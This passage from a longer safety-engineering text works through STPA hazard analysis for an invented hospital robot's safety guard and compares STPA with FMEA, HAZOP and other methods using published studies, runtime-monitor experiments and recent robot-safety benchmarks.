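In the second step, the analyst draws the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. Three controllers matter here:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward staff | Requests to the planner, reset after a stop | What they see and hear, a warning light | Why the robot stopped, whether it is clear to move |
| Planner | Speed and direction of the base, movements of the arm | Cameras, microphones, map | Where people are, what the current job is |
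| Guard | Stop, release | Scanner, bumper, wheel speed, reset button | Whether anything is in the scanner's field, how fast the base is moving, whether a stop is in force |

After a stop has cut the power, release restores it once a member of staff has pressed the reset button. A robot that had stopped close to a wall would detect the wall and immediately stop again, so we assume that release also mutes the scanner while the base moves slowly away from the wall.

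In an STPA diagram, vertical position represents authority. The guard is a simpler layer than the planner and in that sense sits beneath it, but the planner has no authority over the guard, so the diagram places them side by side, above the wheels and the arm and below the staff.

Leveson and Thomas use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. To stop short of a person, the guard needs signals showing whether somebody is in the way and how fast the base is moving, and it has both. To avoid dropping a patient, it would need a signal showing that he is leaning on the arm. The guard's row contains no such signal, so the analyst has found a gap before examining any commands. The planner's row also has a gap, because it contains no signal that the guard has stopped the base.

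Leveson and Thomas write that a control structure diagram doesn't typically capture geometric relationships, such as how close components are to each other. An arrow from the scanner to the guard looks the same whatever the scanner's height, so the analyst has to account for height later, when she considers what the scanner can detect.

### Two commands and eight cells

A command can be unsafe in four ways. A controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it up for the wrong length of time. With two commands, the guard's table has eight cells:

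| Command | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Ended too soon or held too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The base is heading for a visitor (H1) | The robot is in a fire exit during an evacuation (H2). A patient is leaning on the arm (H3). The guard brakes abruptly with hot tea on the tray (H4) | The visitor is already within the stopping distance (H1) | The stop ends while the base is still rolling towards her (H1), or goes on after she has left, with insulin on board (H5) |
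| Release | The robot has pinned somebody against a wall and needs to back away (H1) | A person is standing outside the scanner's view, within reach of the arm (H1) | The planner has not yet cancelled the speed it was commanding before the stop (H1) | The muting ends beside the wall, so the robot stops again in the exit (H2), or it goes on once the base is back at full speed (H1) |

Every cell includes a context because, as Leveson and Thomas point out, engineers would never have put a command in the design if it were unsafe in all circumstances. In the tea example, the guard should stop but brakes too hard. Leveson and Thomas count commands that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction as versions of "given". The last column applies only to commands that last for some time. If the guard sent separate signals to begin and end the muting, the analyst would leave that column blank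 and find the same problems under "too early" and "too late".

All three harmful stops in the "given" column can happen without a fault in the guard. In the earlier sum of remaining harm, they all count towards $G$, the harm that the guard itself causes. The analyst also can't cross out a cell just because another safeguard would probably help. If the scanner missed the visitor, the bumper might limit the harm, but the missing stop stays in the table.

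The same approach works on much larger protective systems. Thomas's MIT doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013), applies it to a valve in a pressurized-water nuclear reactor. When a pipe or tube leaks, closing the valve isolates a steam generator from the rest of the steam system. An operator and three automatic systems can order the valve to close, and a priority module determines which command reaches it.

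Failing to close the valve during a leak is dangerous, but so is closing it if other systems can't take over the cooling, because the steam generator normally carries heat away from the reactor. The closed position is therefore a safe state only while something else is cooling the reactor. Closing the valve too early, while the steam pressure is high, can set off a relief valve. Thomas counts an unwanted reactor shutdown as a hazard, so the analysis also lists closing the valve when nothing is leaking.

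### Generating the contexts

The fire exit is in the robot's table only because somebody thought of it. Thomas wanted to make this less a matter of luck, and gave unsafe control actions a formal structure with four parts:

$$(S, T, A, C)$$

$S$ is the source, the controller that can give the command. $T$ is the type, either "provided" or "not provided". $A$ is the command (the control action), and $C$ is the context. One entry in the guard's table becomes (guard, provided, stop, robot in a fire exit during an evacuation).

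Timing has no type of its own, so Thomas marks it in extra columns or, better, replaces it with a condition. For example, "The robotic arm captures the space vehicle too early" becomes "captures it while its thrusters are on", which an engineer can design against. Similarly, "the guard stops the robot too late" becomes "the guard stops the robot when the visitor is nearer than the stopping distance".

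A context consists of one value for each variable in a list, and the variables come from the process model that the controller would need. For the guard's stop command, the analyst might choose these:

| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Person in the robot's way | Nobody; somebody in the scanner's view; somebody outside it |
| Load | Linen; hot liquid; a person's weight on the arm |
| Place | Away from exits; in an exit with no alarm; in an exit during an evacuation |

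Three variables with three values each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 contexts. The analyst has to consider each context twice, with the stop given and with it withheld, so the full table has 54 rows. A computer can write them out. Thomas (2012), in an earlier report for Sandia National Laboratories under the same title as the thesis, describes what remains as trimming, because engineers only have to delete the rows that aren't hazardous. Here are six of the 27 contexts, with both verdicts on one line:

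| Person in the way | Load | Place | Stop given | Stop not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Linen | Away from exits | No hazard | No hazard |
| In view | Linen | Away from exits | No hazard | H1 |
| Outside view | Linen | Away from exits | No hazard | H1 |
| Nobody | Person's weight | Away from exits | H3 | No hazard |
| In view | Hot liquid | Away from exits | H4 | H1 |
| In view | Linen | Exit during an evacuation | H2 | H1 |

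In the last two lines, the guard does harm whether it stops the robot or not. Thomas has a formal check for such conflicts. Let $HP$ be true if providing a command leads to a hazard, and $HNP$ if not providing it does. A consistent design has to satisfy

$$HP(H_i, S, A, C) \Rightarrow \neg HNP(H_j, S, A, C)$$

for every context $C$ and every pair of hazards $H_i$ and $H_j$. If it doesn't, Thomas says, the design or its requirements contain a flaw, which software can detect but engineers have to resolve. His own example is a train with a fire on board. If the doors open while the train is moving, passengers may fall out, and if they stay shut, passengers are trapped. He suggests letting people escape into the next carriage while the train brakes.

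The hospital robot has many conflicts. Suppose that an abrupt stop is hazardous when there is hot liquid on the tray, when a patient's weight is on the arm, or when the robot is in an exit during an evacuation. Suppose also that carrying on is hazardous whenever somebody is in the way. Then stopping is hazardous in 21 of the 27 contexts, and not stopping is hazardous in 18. Both are hazardous in 14 contexts, and neither is hazardous in just two.

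These numbers are not probabilities. The robot might spend 99% of its time carrying linen or tablets along corridors with no alarm sounding, and there might be only one evacuation in ten years, yet evacuation would still account for a third of the table. A hospital with limited money needs to know which rows matter most. Berger suggests ranking STPA's results with risk priority numbers, but that is the same kind of score that ranked scuffed skirting boards above a fatal fall.

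The table is more useful for showing what the guard can't distinguish. Thomas requires a controller's process model to include at least every variable that appears in its hazardous contexts. Of the three variables here, the guard has only part of one, because it registers only whether something is in the scanner's field. However good its components, it can therefore sort the 27 contexts into only two groups, nine with the field occupied and 18 with it clear. It stops the robot in all nine occupied contexts, although stopping is free of hazard in only two of them, and lets the robot drive on in all 18 clear ones, although somebody is in the way in nine.

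### Complete relative to what

The table covers every combination of the values the analyst chose, but it may not cover everything that can happen on a ward. It is complete only relative to a model, and Ladkin thought any decent method could offer that kind of completeness.

A variable may be missing. If a patient's drip line has caught on the arm, driving on will pull it out, but none of the 54 rows mentions drip lines. A controller may also be missing from the diagram. Many fire doors close automatically when the alarm sounds, and a robot that stops in the doorway will hold one open and let smoke through. An analyst who drew only the staff, the planner and the guard would not examine the fire-door controller's commands. The generated list is therefore a superset, as Thomas calls it, only of the hazardous control actions that the chosen controllers, commands and variables can express.

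He acknowledges this, writing that the approach "still relies on the user's ability to identify the relevant context variables and values". He argues that no method can avoid this task, so it is better to do it explicitly. He suggests starting with a hazard and splitting it into the quantities it depends on. For a machine that treats tumours with protons, the irradiated area depends on where the patient is, which depends on the position of the table and the patient's position on it. Splitting H1 in the same way gives the distance to the person and the stopping distance, and then the speed, the braking delay and the grip of the floor. This would probably lead an analyst to consider wet floors, but not drip lines.

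Thomas's train door example shows how much the analysis depends on judgement. The table for giving the "open" command has three variables: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is at a platform. The table for withholding the command needs a fourth, whether somebody is caught in the doorway.

Even STPA's list of four ways a command can be unsafe has changed, though Leveson and Thomas call it "provably complete". According to Thomas's thesis, early applications of STPA did not include commands applied for too long. He added that category in 2011, after his more systematic procedure revealed hazardous commands that nobody had found before. The present four may well be exhaustive, but engineers used a shorter list for a while without noticing the gap.

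His defence is nevertheless reasonable. A nurse who is shown three variables can ask "what about drips?" much more easily than she could spot a gap in a list of several hundred component failures. But a fourth variable with three values would increase the table to 162 rows, and an open-ended planner will keep giving people reasons to add more variables. Merging rows helps a little. Thomas reduces the eight contexts for opening the train doors to five by marking variables that make no difference.

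### How the commands go wrong

In the fourth step, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe control action to what could cause it. The guard may have failed, or its rules or process model may be wrong. The analyst also looks for cases in which the guard gives the right command but the robot doesn't carry it out properly. Berger finds the handbook rather vague about this step. Thomas can generate scenario outlines from his tables, but people still have to supply most of the specific causes.

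For example, the robot has stopped beside a bed because a visitor's foot crossed the scanner's plane. The visitor steps back, and a nurse on the far side presses reset. Meanwhile, the patient has leaned out to look, and his head is above the scanner's plane and within reach of the arm. The nurse believes the robot checks for people before it moves, while the guard's designers assumed that anyone who pressed reset would already have checked. The guard releases the robot, and the arm hits the patient. Leveson and Thomas warn about arrangements like this, in which several controllers act on the same process and each assumes another has taken responsibility.

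The guard is not connected to the fire alarm, so when people evacuating the building walk through the scanner's field, the robot stops in the fire exit. The staff who could reset it are busy moving patients. If one of them does press the reset button, the robot starts moving slowly through the crowd with its scanner muted.

In a third scenario, the guard commands the stop in time, but the brakes lock the wheels and the robot slides across a freshly mopped floor. The wheel-speed sensor correctly reports zero. Leveson and Thomas use the same example, with an aircraft, to show that a signal can be accurate but misleading. If the guard also keeps the arm folded when the robot is moving fast, the zero reading will cause it to let the arm unfold while the robot is still sliding.

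Leveson and Thomas regard listing single factors as the most common mistake when identifying causes, because it turns the exercise back into an FMEA. If an analyst listed only "wheel-speed sensor" here, an engineer would buy a more reliable sensor, which would report the same misleading zero.

### Who can enforce the constraints

The analyst turns each unsafe control action round to get a constraint on a controller. Because the guard must not release the robot while somebody is within reach of the arm, for example, some controller has to be able to detect that person. Sorting the constraints by what it would take to enforce them shows how much of the work the guard can do:

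| Constraint | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Stop the base before it reaches a person in the scanner's view | The guard as built |
| End the muting after the base has crept half a metre | The guard as built |
| Do not release the robot while somebody is within reach of the arm | A sensor at arm height |
| Do not let a patient fall who is leaning on the arm | A force sensor, and joints that lock when the power goes off |
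| Do not treat a sliding robot as a stationary one | A measurement of movement that doesn't depend on the wheels |
| Do not spill hot liquid when braking | Gentler braking and a lower speed, or cups with lids |
| Do not resume an old speed command after a stop | The planner |
| Do not wait in an exit route | The planner, with a map of the exits |
| Clear the robot from an exit when the alarm sounds | The building's alarm system and a named member of staff |

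A conventional hazard list would probably have produced the first two constraints too. The others are most of what the analysis has added, and the guard can't enforce any of them in its present form.

Some constraints are hard to assign, such as the one for carrying hot liquid. With the delay of 0.2 seconds and the deceleration of 1 m/s² used earlier, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.7 metres to stop. If it brakes at a gentler 0.3 m/s² to keep the tea in the cup, it needs almost 1.9 metres. To stop that gently within 0.7 metres, it would have to travel at just under 0.6 m/s. The guard could enforce that limit if it had a signal for hot liquid, but a tray sensor that measures weight can't distinguish tea from cold water.

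The planner has the information, because a nurse asked it to fetch tea. But if the guard relies on the planner to report what is on the tray, the guard loses some of the independence that made it worth having. The hospital could instead run the robot slowly all the time, which would make deliveries later. Lids would be cheaper and would remove most of the hazard without involving the guard.

The obvious rule for exits, that the guard should not stop the robot during an alarm, is also a bad one, because the robot could run into people who are trying to leave. It is better to keep the robot out of exits unless it is passing straight through. The guard then has to choose between H1 and H2 less often, although a robot that is passing through when the alarm sounds can still get stuck.

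The last three constraints don't belong in the guard's specification. If a manufacturer supplies the guard and the hospital manages the building, somebody has to hand these constraints over, or neither organisation will enforce them.

### Turning constraints into runtime checks

Engineers can turn some constraints into software monitors, which check that a condition still holds while the system runs. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) does this for a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. The system warns the driver and then brakes in three stages as the car gets closer to an obstacle. The brake controller reports the current stage to a separate speed controller, which should then release the throttle.

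The analysis produced a partial table of 15 unsafe control actions. Gautham and colleagues worked out scenarios for some of them and sorted the causes by where in the system they arise. Data monitors check the signals from sensors and controllers, network monitors check whether messages arrive correctly and on time, and functional monitors check whether a controller's output fits its input. Three of the resulting rules, in simplified notation, are:

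$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{reported stage is 1, 2 or 3} &\Rightarrow \text{throttle released} \\
\text{deceleration} > D_{\text{safe}} &\Rightarrow \text{reported stage} \neq 0 \\
\text{time between two messages} &< T_{\text{safe}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first rule applies to the speed controller, the second to the brake controller and the third to the network between them.

In the first test, a fault injected into the stage signal made the car brake without the speed controller detecting it. The throttle stayed on, and the distance to the obstacle fell to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. The functional monitor at the brake controller detected the fault well before the distance became unsafe. The monitors at the speed controller and on the network detected nothing, because the speed controller was responding correctly to the signal it had received and the network was working normally.

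The second test simulated an attacker who sent extra messages over the car's internal network, delaying the distance and speed data sent to the brake controller. The network monitor detected the attack first. A functional monitor detected it later, using a rule that the car must be slowing down if it would hit the obstacle before it could stop.

The tests show that engineers can turn an STPA table into working checks, and that it matters where they put those checks. The tests are weak evidence about how many dangers such checks would catch. Gautham and colleagues ran both tests in simulation and injected faults from the same scenarios they had used to design the monitors. They don't report detection rates or false alarms, or compare their monitors with ones derived from a HAZOP or an FMEA. Both tests also started with a fault or an attack, so they don't show how the monitors would perform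 when every component is working as specified.

The hospital robot could use similar checks, with invented limits:

- If a stop has been in force for half a second, the planner's speed command must be zero.
- If the wheels report zero speed, the scanner's distances to the walls must not be changing.
- The gap between two scanner messages must be less than 0.1 seconds.

The first check would detect, before anybody presses reset, that the planner is still sending its old speed command. The second would detect a robot sliding on a wet floor, using the robot's existing sensors, though a bed being wheeled past could make it give a wrong result. The third limits how out of date the guard's information can be. At 1 m/s, every tenth of a second of delay adds 10 centimetres to the stopping distance. None of the three would help the patient leaning on the arm, because a monitor can only check what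 some sensor measures.

Engineers also have to decide what happens when a check fails. Cutting the power is probably right when a scanner message arrives late in an empty corridor, but it could also stop the robot in a fire exit or while it is carrying tea. The analyst therefore has to add the monitor's stop command to the table and go through the four columns again.

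## Whether STPA finds what the older methods miss

The hospital robot example can show how STPA works but not whether it finds more hazards than FMEA or HAZOP, because an invented robot has only the hazards its inventor thought of. Analysts must apply the methods to the same real system and compare the lists to find out. The comparisons so far suggest that STPA and FMEA each catch some hazards the other misses. They give much less support to the idea that STPA makes the older methods unnecessary.

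*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, which applies STPA to the robot, notes that engineers often describe the causes STPA finds as a superset of those found by traditional techniques. If that were literally true, a team that had finished an STPA would find no new causes by doing an FMEA.

### What the developers reported

Some of the strongest results come from people who helped to develop STPA, including two comparisons that Sulaman and colleagues summarise. Ishimatsu and colleagues (2014) compared an STPA of a Japanese cargo spacecraft, the H-II Transfer Vehicle, with the fault trees used to certify it. They concluded that STPA had identified every cause in the older analysis and others, including some in the software and the system design. Fleming and colleagues (2013) studied a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude in places, such as over oceans, where the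 usual radar separation rules would stop them. They found 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analysis documents.

Leveson and Thomas co-wrote both papers, but other engineers can read the 19 requirements and judge whether they matter. The bigger problem is that both papers compare a new analysis with a finished one, and a second look nearly always adds something. The two defence contractors described earlier used the same methods, yet the second one's final log added six hazards to the first one's 40. To know how much of the improvement was due to STPA, Fleming and colleagues would have needed a second team to spend the same time repeating the official method.

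### One braking system, two analysts

Sulaman and colleagues ran a more even comparison on a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and, if the driver doesn't respond, brakes and cuts the engine's torque. The system is therefore a guard, and the more complex controller above it is the driver.

Sardar Muhammad Sulaman, then a doctoral student, had already analysed the system with STPA. Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues (2014) say in *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA* that two of them, with at most five years' experience in the field, did this work, but the later paper credits Sulaman alone. Armin Beer, a consultant with about 25 years in software testing, did the FMEA from the same documents without seeing the STPA results. Neither analysis had a time limit, and the team's rough impression was that they took about equally long.

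Beer listed 21 hazards and Sulaman 22. The team counted 13 as common to both lists and 30 as distinct. It also sorted the hazards into five types, and a hazard could belong to more than one. Converting the published percentages into counts gives:

| Type of hazard | STPA only | FMEA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component interaction | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
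| System | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are correct only if the two lists share 11 hazards, not 13. Two of Sulaman's entries each matched two of Beer's, so the overlap is 13 if counted by Beer's entries and 11 if counted by Sulaman's. With an overlap of 11, there are also 11 hazards that appear only on the STPA list, although the paper's diagram shows nine.

Sulaman and colleagues call the results similar because the totals are almost equal and neither method missed a whole type of hazard that the other found. Beer's FMEA contained three of the five interaction hazards, which counts against the claim that FMEA can't find them. Sulaman's STPA contained all five, but if each of the two extra hazards had been equally likely to turn up on either list, both would have been on the STPA list one time in four by chance. The team attributes the empty last row to how little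 the system involves people.

### Braking for no reason

More interestingly, three of the hazards found only with STPA are versions of the same event, in which the car brakes unnecessarily. Any harm from this braking is part of $G$, the harm that the guard itself causes, in the earlier sum of remaining harm.

An FMEA can include this event. Sulaman and colleagues even use false brake activation as their example of a failure mode when explaining the method, but it isn't one of Beer's 21 rows. He did record that the system might keep running when it should have stopped. STPA requires the analyst to ask when giving each command would cause harm, so she is less likely to overlook needless braking. This supports Leveson's school better than the totals do, because it shows how the questions an analyst asks can change what she finds.

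Other hazards appeared only on Beer's list, such as an attacker who imitates a sensor and an operating system that performs too poorly to handle communications. Five of the eight hazards found only with FMEA had the highest severity score. The 2014 paper suggested that STPA helps analysts with limited experience find a complete set of catastrophic hazards. The later paper repeats this suggestion, although its own comparison is evidence against it.

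STPA produced more detailed causes than FMEA. Beer often wrote "software defect", while Sulaman distinguished between a missing message, a late message and a controller with an incomplete process model. The team attributes this mainly to STPA's keywords, such as "provided" and "not provided". A HAZOP also works through a list of guide words, so STPA may not have this advantage over HAZOP.

### How many hazards escaped both analysts

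With two lists, the capture-recapture formula gives a rough estimate of what both analysts missed:

$$\frac{21 \times 22}{13} \approx 35.5$$

They found 30 distinct hazards, so they may both have missed five or six others. But the estimate depends on how the entries are matched. Merging Beer's two pairs leaves him with 19 entries, 11 of them shared, and the formula gives 22 × 19 / 11 = 38, or eight missed hazards.

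Some of the unmatched entries also look alike. Sulaman listed incorrect input from the object-detection system, with a malfunctioning camera or radar as a possible cause, and Beer listed "erroneous radar and camera". Sulaman listed a missing brake signal, and Beer listed a failure to activate the automatic brakes. Counting both pairs as matches raises the overlap to 13 and lowers the number of distinct hazards to 28. The estimated total falls to about 32, which leaves about four hazards unlisted.

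The true number could lie outside this range, because the biases described earlier probably pull the estimate in both directions here.

Most of the entries are also causes rather than hazards in the sense used here. The STPA list has separate entries for wrong brake pressure due to a missing vehicle-status signal and due to a missing object-status signal. Sulaman and colleagues had acknowledged in 2014 that these are the same hazard with different causes. If only distinct dangerous states were counted, both lists would shrink to a handful of entries, such as the car failing to brake, braking needlessly, or continuing to brake after the danger has passed. The two analysts might then have agreed almost completely. That would help somebody designing a guard, which mostly has to recognise states, but it would make the methods even harder to tell apart by this comparison.

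The most serious weakness is that only one analyst applied each method, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the analyst. Beer had far more experience than Sulaman, which could have hidden an advantage of STPA. It is also possible that FMEA is the better method and that Sulaman was the more imaginative analyst.

### Scoring a list for false alarms

Counting hazards also favors methods that produce long lists. Sulaman and colleagues define an effective method as one that finds many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones, but they don't report how many entries were irrelevant.

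Signal detection theory, which originally dealt with picking out signals from noise, takes both into account. The scorer compares an analyst's list with a reference list. An entry on both is a hit ($H$), and a reference entry that the analyst left out is a miss ($M$). An entry that only the analyst has is a false alarm ($F$), and a candidate that neither list includes is a correct rejection ($C$). *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) combines the four in the Matthews correlation coefficient:

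$$\text{MCC} = \frac{HC - FM}{\sqrt{(H+F)(H+M)(C+F)(C+M)}}$$

A score of 1 means the lists agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the study, 0.2 counts as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong.

Suppose experts consider 100 possible hazards for the hospital robot and judge 20 of them to be real. Two analysts then choose from the same 100:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | MCC |
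|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst with 30 entries | 12 | 8 | 18 | 62 | 0.33 |
| Analyst with 60 entries | 16 | 4 | 44 | 36 | 0.20 |

The second analyst finds more of the real hazards but gets the lower score because she is less selective.

In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) used signal detection to compare STPA with two other systems-based methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. EAST-BL looks for risks that arise when links between tasks, people and information break, and Net-HARMS for risks that emerge when other risks interact. The researchers measured validity by comparing the analyses with a reference standard, and reliability by comparing each analyst's results from two occasions.

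STPA produced the most risks. But all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The methods may still not be equally good, since a small study can miss a real difference. The reliability results also make the braking system comparison look less dependable. If an analyst's second attempt agrees only moderately with her first, Sulaman and Beer might have found a different overlap if they had repeated their work a month later.

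The team also had a stake in the result, since Neville Stanton helped to develop EAST-BL and Paul Salmon helped to develop Net-HARMS. They had some reason to want STPA to do worse, but their own methods did no better, which makes the result more believable.

### When a false alarm is a real hazard

The scoring treats the reference list as correct, although experts can miss hazards too. An analyst who thought of the patient leaning out of bed for her blanket would lose points if the experts had missed it. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared participants' Net-HARMS analyses with one that Dallat and Salmon had largely written. Subject-matter experts who reviewed the participants' false alarms found that some might be credible risks.

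Correct rejections are also hard to count, because an analyst who is free to write down anything has no fixed set of candidates to reject. If the experts in the hospital example had started with 1,000 possibilities, and the first analyst had correctly ignored the 900 extra ones, her score would have risen from 0.33 to 0.48 without any change to her list. This makes scores from different studies hard to compare.

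Dallat and colleagues also found that individual participants did poorly but that validity improved significantly when they pooled the analyses. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* points out that pooling adds false alarms as well as hits. Pooling is usually still worthwhile for a hazard list, because somebody can delete a false alarm in a few minutes, whereas a missed hazard may injure a patient. It is less worthwhile if engineers turn every entry into another reason for the guard to stop.

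Some evidence suggests that the systems-theoretic approach makes analysts more consistent. The 2023 study tested CAST, STAMP's method for investigating accidents. Thirty safety practitioners used CAST and two other methods to analyse a fatal collision between an automated Uber test car and a pedestrian, then repeated the analyses four weeks later. The study compared ten of them with one another and found a median hit rate of 57% for CAST and 42% for each of the other methods, a significant difference.

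But the participants only had to place contributing factors in a diagram and classify them, because the organisers had given them a list of those factors. The result shows that people sort known factors more consistently with CAST, but sorting them is easier than finding a hazard that nobody has written down.

### Comparisons with HAZOP and other methods

HAZOP is a harder test for STPA than FMEA, which starts with parts that fail. In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun, Li and Zio (2022) applied all four methods to an automatic emergency braking system much like Sulaman's. FRAM traces how normal variations in a system's functions can combine. They judged the methods with a theory of why people accept and use new technology, and discussed the advantages of each and how to combine them. That can help a company choose a method its engineers will be willing to use, but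 their willingness doesn't show how many hazards the method finds.

Other researchers have been more favourable to STPA. According to the survey in *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, two comparisons of methods for autonomous ships concluded that STPA was the one able to cover the most important hazards. For groups of mobile robots, Bensaci and colleagues compared STPA with bowtie analysis, which sets out an event's causes on one side and its consequences on the other. They judged STPA superior but recommended using both. Rokseth and colleagues recommended STPA together with FMEA for maritime systems.

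Hospitals already combine methods to some extent. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 11 studies that used fault trees, nine of which also used FMEA. Six of the studies in the review used STPA.

### The objection that STPA is another list

The main objection to STPA is that it also depends on people making lists. If the analyst leaves out a circumstance, such as the caught drip line missing from the hospital robot's table, STPA has no way to restore it. The paper on the dressing robot acknowledges that the possible human actions in a given context "could be numerous", so its analysis starts from a task scenario and picks out the essential ones.

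The braking system shows that an analyst can miss a hazard even when the table has a cell for it. The system resets itself when the driver responds to a warning by braking. Unless the system immediately reassesses the danger, a driver who presses the pedal too lightly might therefore cancel the automatic braking and hit the car in front, even if no component has failed.

Neither list contains this hazard. Sulaman's table does have a cell for an unsafe reset signal, but he rated it negligible because the automatic braking would prevent a collision. The reset may be what switches that braking off, so he seems to have been wrong to dismiss a signal that STPA had led him to examine.

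Leveson's school can reply that STPA searches a different space. FMEA asks how each part might fail, while STPA asks when each command might do harm. A hazard that is nearly invisible to one question may be obvious from the other. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the probabilities that two independent analyses miss a particular hazard. Averaged over all hazards, the share that both miss is

$$\overline{m_1 m_2} = \overline{m_1}\,\overline{m_2} + \operatorname{Cov}(m_1, m_2)$$

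Two equally skilled teams using the same method find the same hazards difficult, so the covariance between their chances of missing each hazard is positive or at best zero. The covariance can be negative if the teams use different methods, and together they then miss fewer hazards than the product of their separate miss rates would suggest.

Suppose a machine has 30 hazards that involve broken parts and 30 that involve interactions. An FMEA team finds each of the first kind with probability 0.9 and each of the second with probability 0.2. For an STPA team, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.8. The expected numbers of missed hazards are:

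| Two independent analyses | Broken parts missed | Interactions missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA and FMEA | 0.3 | 19.2 | 19.5 |
| STPA and STPA | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| FMEA and STPA | 1.8 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

With these numbers, a hospital that could afford two analyses should do one STPA and one FMEA, even though STPA is the better method overall. This is a reason not to replace FMEA with STPA.

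Real methods probably differ less than this. In the braking comparison, each list contained 15 of the 21 component failures, so STPA was no worse at finding them. However, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Goncalves Filho et al., 2019) reports that when CAST and AcciMap, another systems-based method, were applied to the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea, the causal factors they identified overlapped by as little as 8%. Differences in wording could explain some of that gap, and the study concerned an accident that had already happened.

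HAZOP and STPA may also look for many of the same hazards. STPA's "not given" resembles HAZOP's guide word "no", and a HAZOP team that works through messages between a person and a robot will ask many of the questions an STPA analyst asks about commands. If so, STPA would add less to a good HAZOP than to an FMEA.

The objection is right about completeness, since comparing lists can't reveal hazards that neither method could find. But STPA can still find hazards that an FMEA misses. An experienced engineer's FMEA omitted needless braking, which appeared three times in a less experienced analyst's STPA. That is a good reason to do the extra analysis for a guard, because its designers tend to assume that its action is harmless.

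### Language models as another analyst

A language model can draft an FMEA or an STPA table in minutes, so a second or third list takes very little work to produce. How much such a list helps still depends on how many real hazards it adds and how many false alarms somebody has to read to find them.

Suppose a model proposes 400 entries for the hospital robot, and 20 of them are real hazards the team had missed. At three minutes per entry, the team would need 20 hours to review the list, or one hour for each new hazard, which would be well worth the time. But a tired reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each entry could easily delete some of the 20, much as Sulaman dismissed the unsafe reset.

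Ten lists from the same model may differ in wording but draw on the same knowledge, so they can all leave out the same hazard. Telling the model to use FMEA for one list and STPA for another should help somewhat because the questions change, but the model still has the same knowledge of hospital wards.

An engineer can also use STPA to examine the model's part in the analysis. The model's output influences what the team does next, so an omission can be dangerous if the team takes a long and fluent list to be complete, and so can a plausible but false entry if it leads to a guard that stops the robot in the wrong place. The list can also come too early. If team members see it before writing their own, they are likely to think along the same lines, and any agreement between the two lists means very little. The team should therefore write its own list first.

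## Guards beneath controllers whose behaviour is not specified in advance

A team can write a hazard list only for tasks it knows about. The hospital robot's planner is open-ended, so staff and patients will ask it for things the engineers never considered, while the guard beneath it stays the same. The guard's ability to protect people then depends mostly on whether its sensors measure something that reveals the danger.

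### More variables than anyone can list

The context table for the guard's stop command had three variables with three values each, which made 27 contexts. New tasks bring new objects and places. Once the robot also waters plants, holds doors and fetches walking frames, the analyst may need variables for wet floors, drip lines, oxygen tubing and much else. With ten more three-valued variables, the number of contexts is

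$$3^{13} = 1{,}594{,}323$$

An analyst would have to judge each context twice, once with the stop given and once with it withheld, for a total of about 3.2 million verdicts. At ten seconds each, this would take more than four working years.

Most hazards probably depend on only a few variables at a time, which makes the size of the table less of a problem. There are 286 ways to choose three of the 13 variables and 27 ways to set their values, which gives 7,722 combinations. At the same pace, an analyst could judge all of them in about 43 hours.

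However, she can do this only after somebody has thought of the 13 variables, and no shortcut will supply a variable that everyone has missed. *HomeGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard for household robots, raises both problems. It argues that rule-based guards struggle in rooms full of objects because the interactions multiply and engineers can't practically write every condition by hand. It proposes using a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to judge the risk instead.

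### Dangers that distance and force don't reveal

Suppose the robot takes one patient's heart tablets to another patient. It drives slowly, stops at the right distance and puts the tablets down gently. The scanner, bumper and force sensor give the same readings as they would for a correct delivery, so a guard that relies on them has to treat the two deliveries alike. If one delivery in 1,000 goes to the wrong patient, the guard can prevent it only by stopping the other 999 too.

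*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested dangers of this kind in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Each dangerous task had a harmless twin that needed almost the same motion, such as handing a baby a toy instead of a knife. The researchers trained four models only on the harmless tasks. As the models got better at these in simulation, they also completed more of the dangerous ones.

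The same thing happened with a real robot arm. The researchers used a soft mannequin in place of the baby and harmless stand-ins for dangerous items. The arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the matched unsafe ones. In the baby task, the figures were 89% and 82%.

The small difference between the safe and unsafe figures isn't good evidence of caution, since a robot can also fail a dangerous task by dropping something. Chen and colleagues recorded how often a model reached the critical point just before the harm. When the simulated task was to push an object into a power socket, one model succeeded in 34% of trials and another in 36%, but the first reached the critical point in 62% and the second in 46%. Clumsiness prevented some accidents that a better gripper would allow.

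A vision-language model added as a judge detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test and 93% of those that could injure a person, but none of the hazards to property. Throwing away a wallet looks much like throwing away rubbish unless the judge accounts for the wallet's value to its owner.

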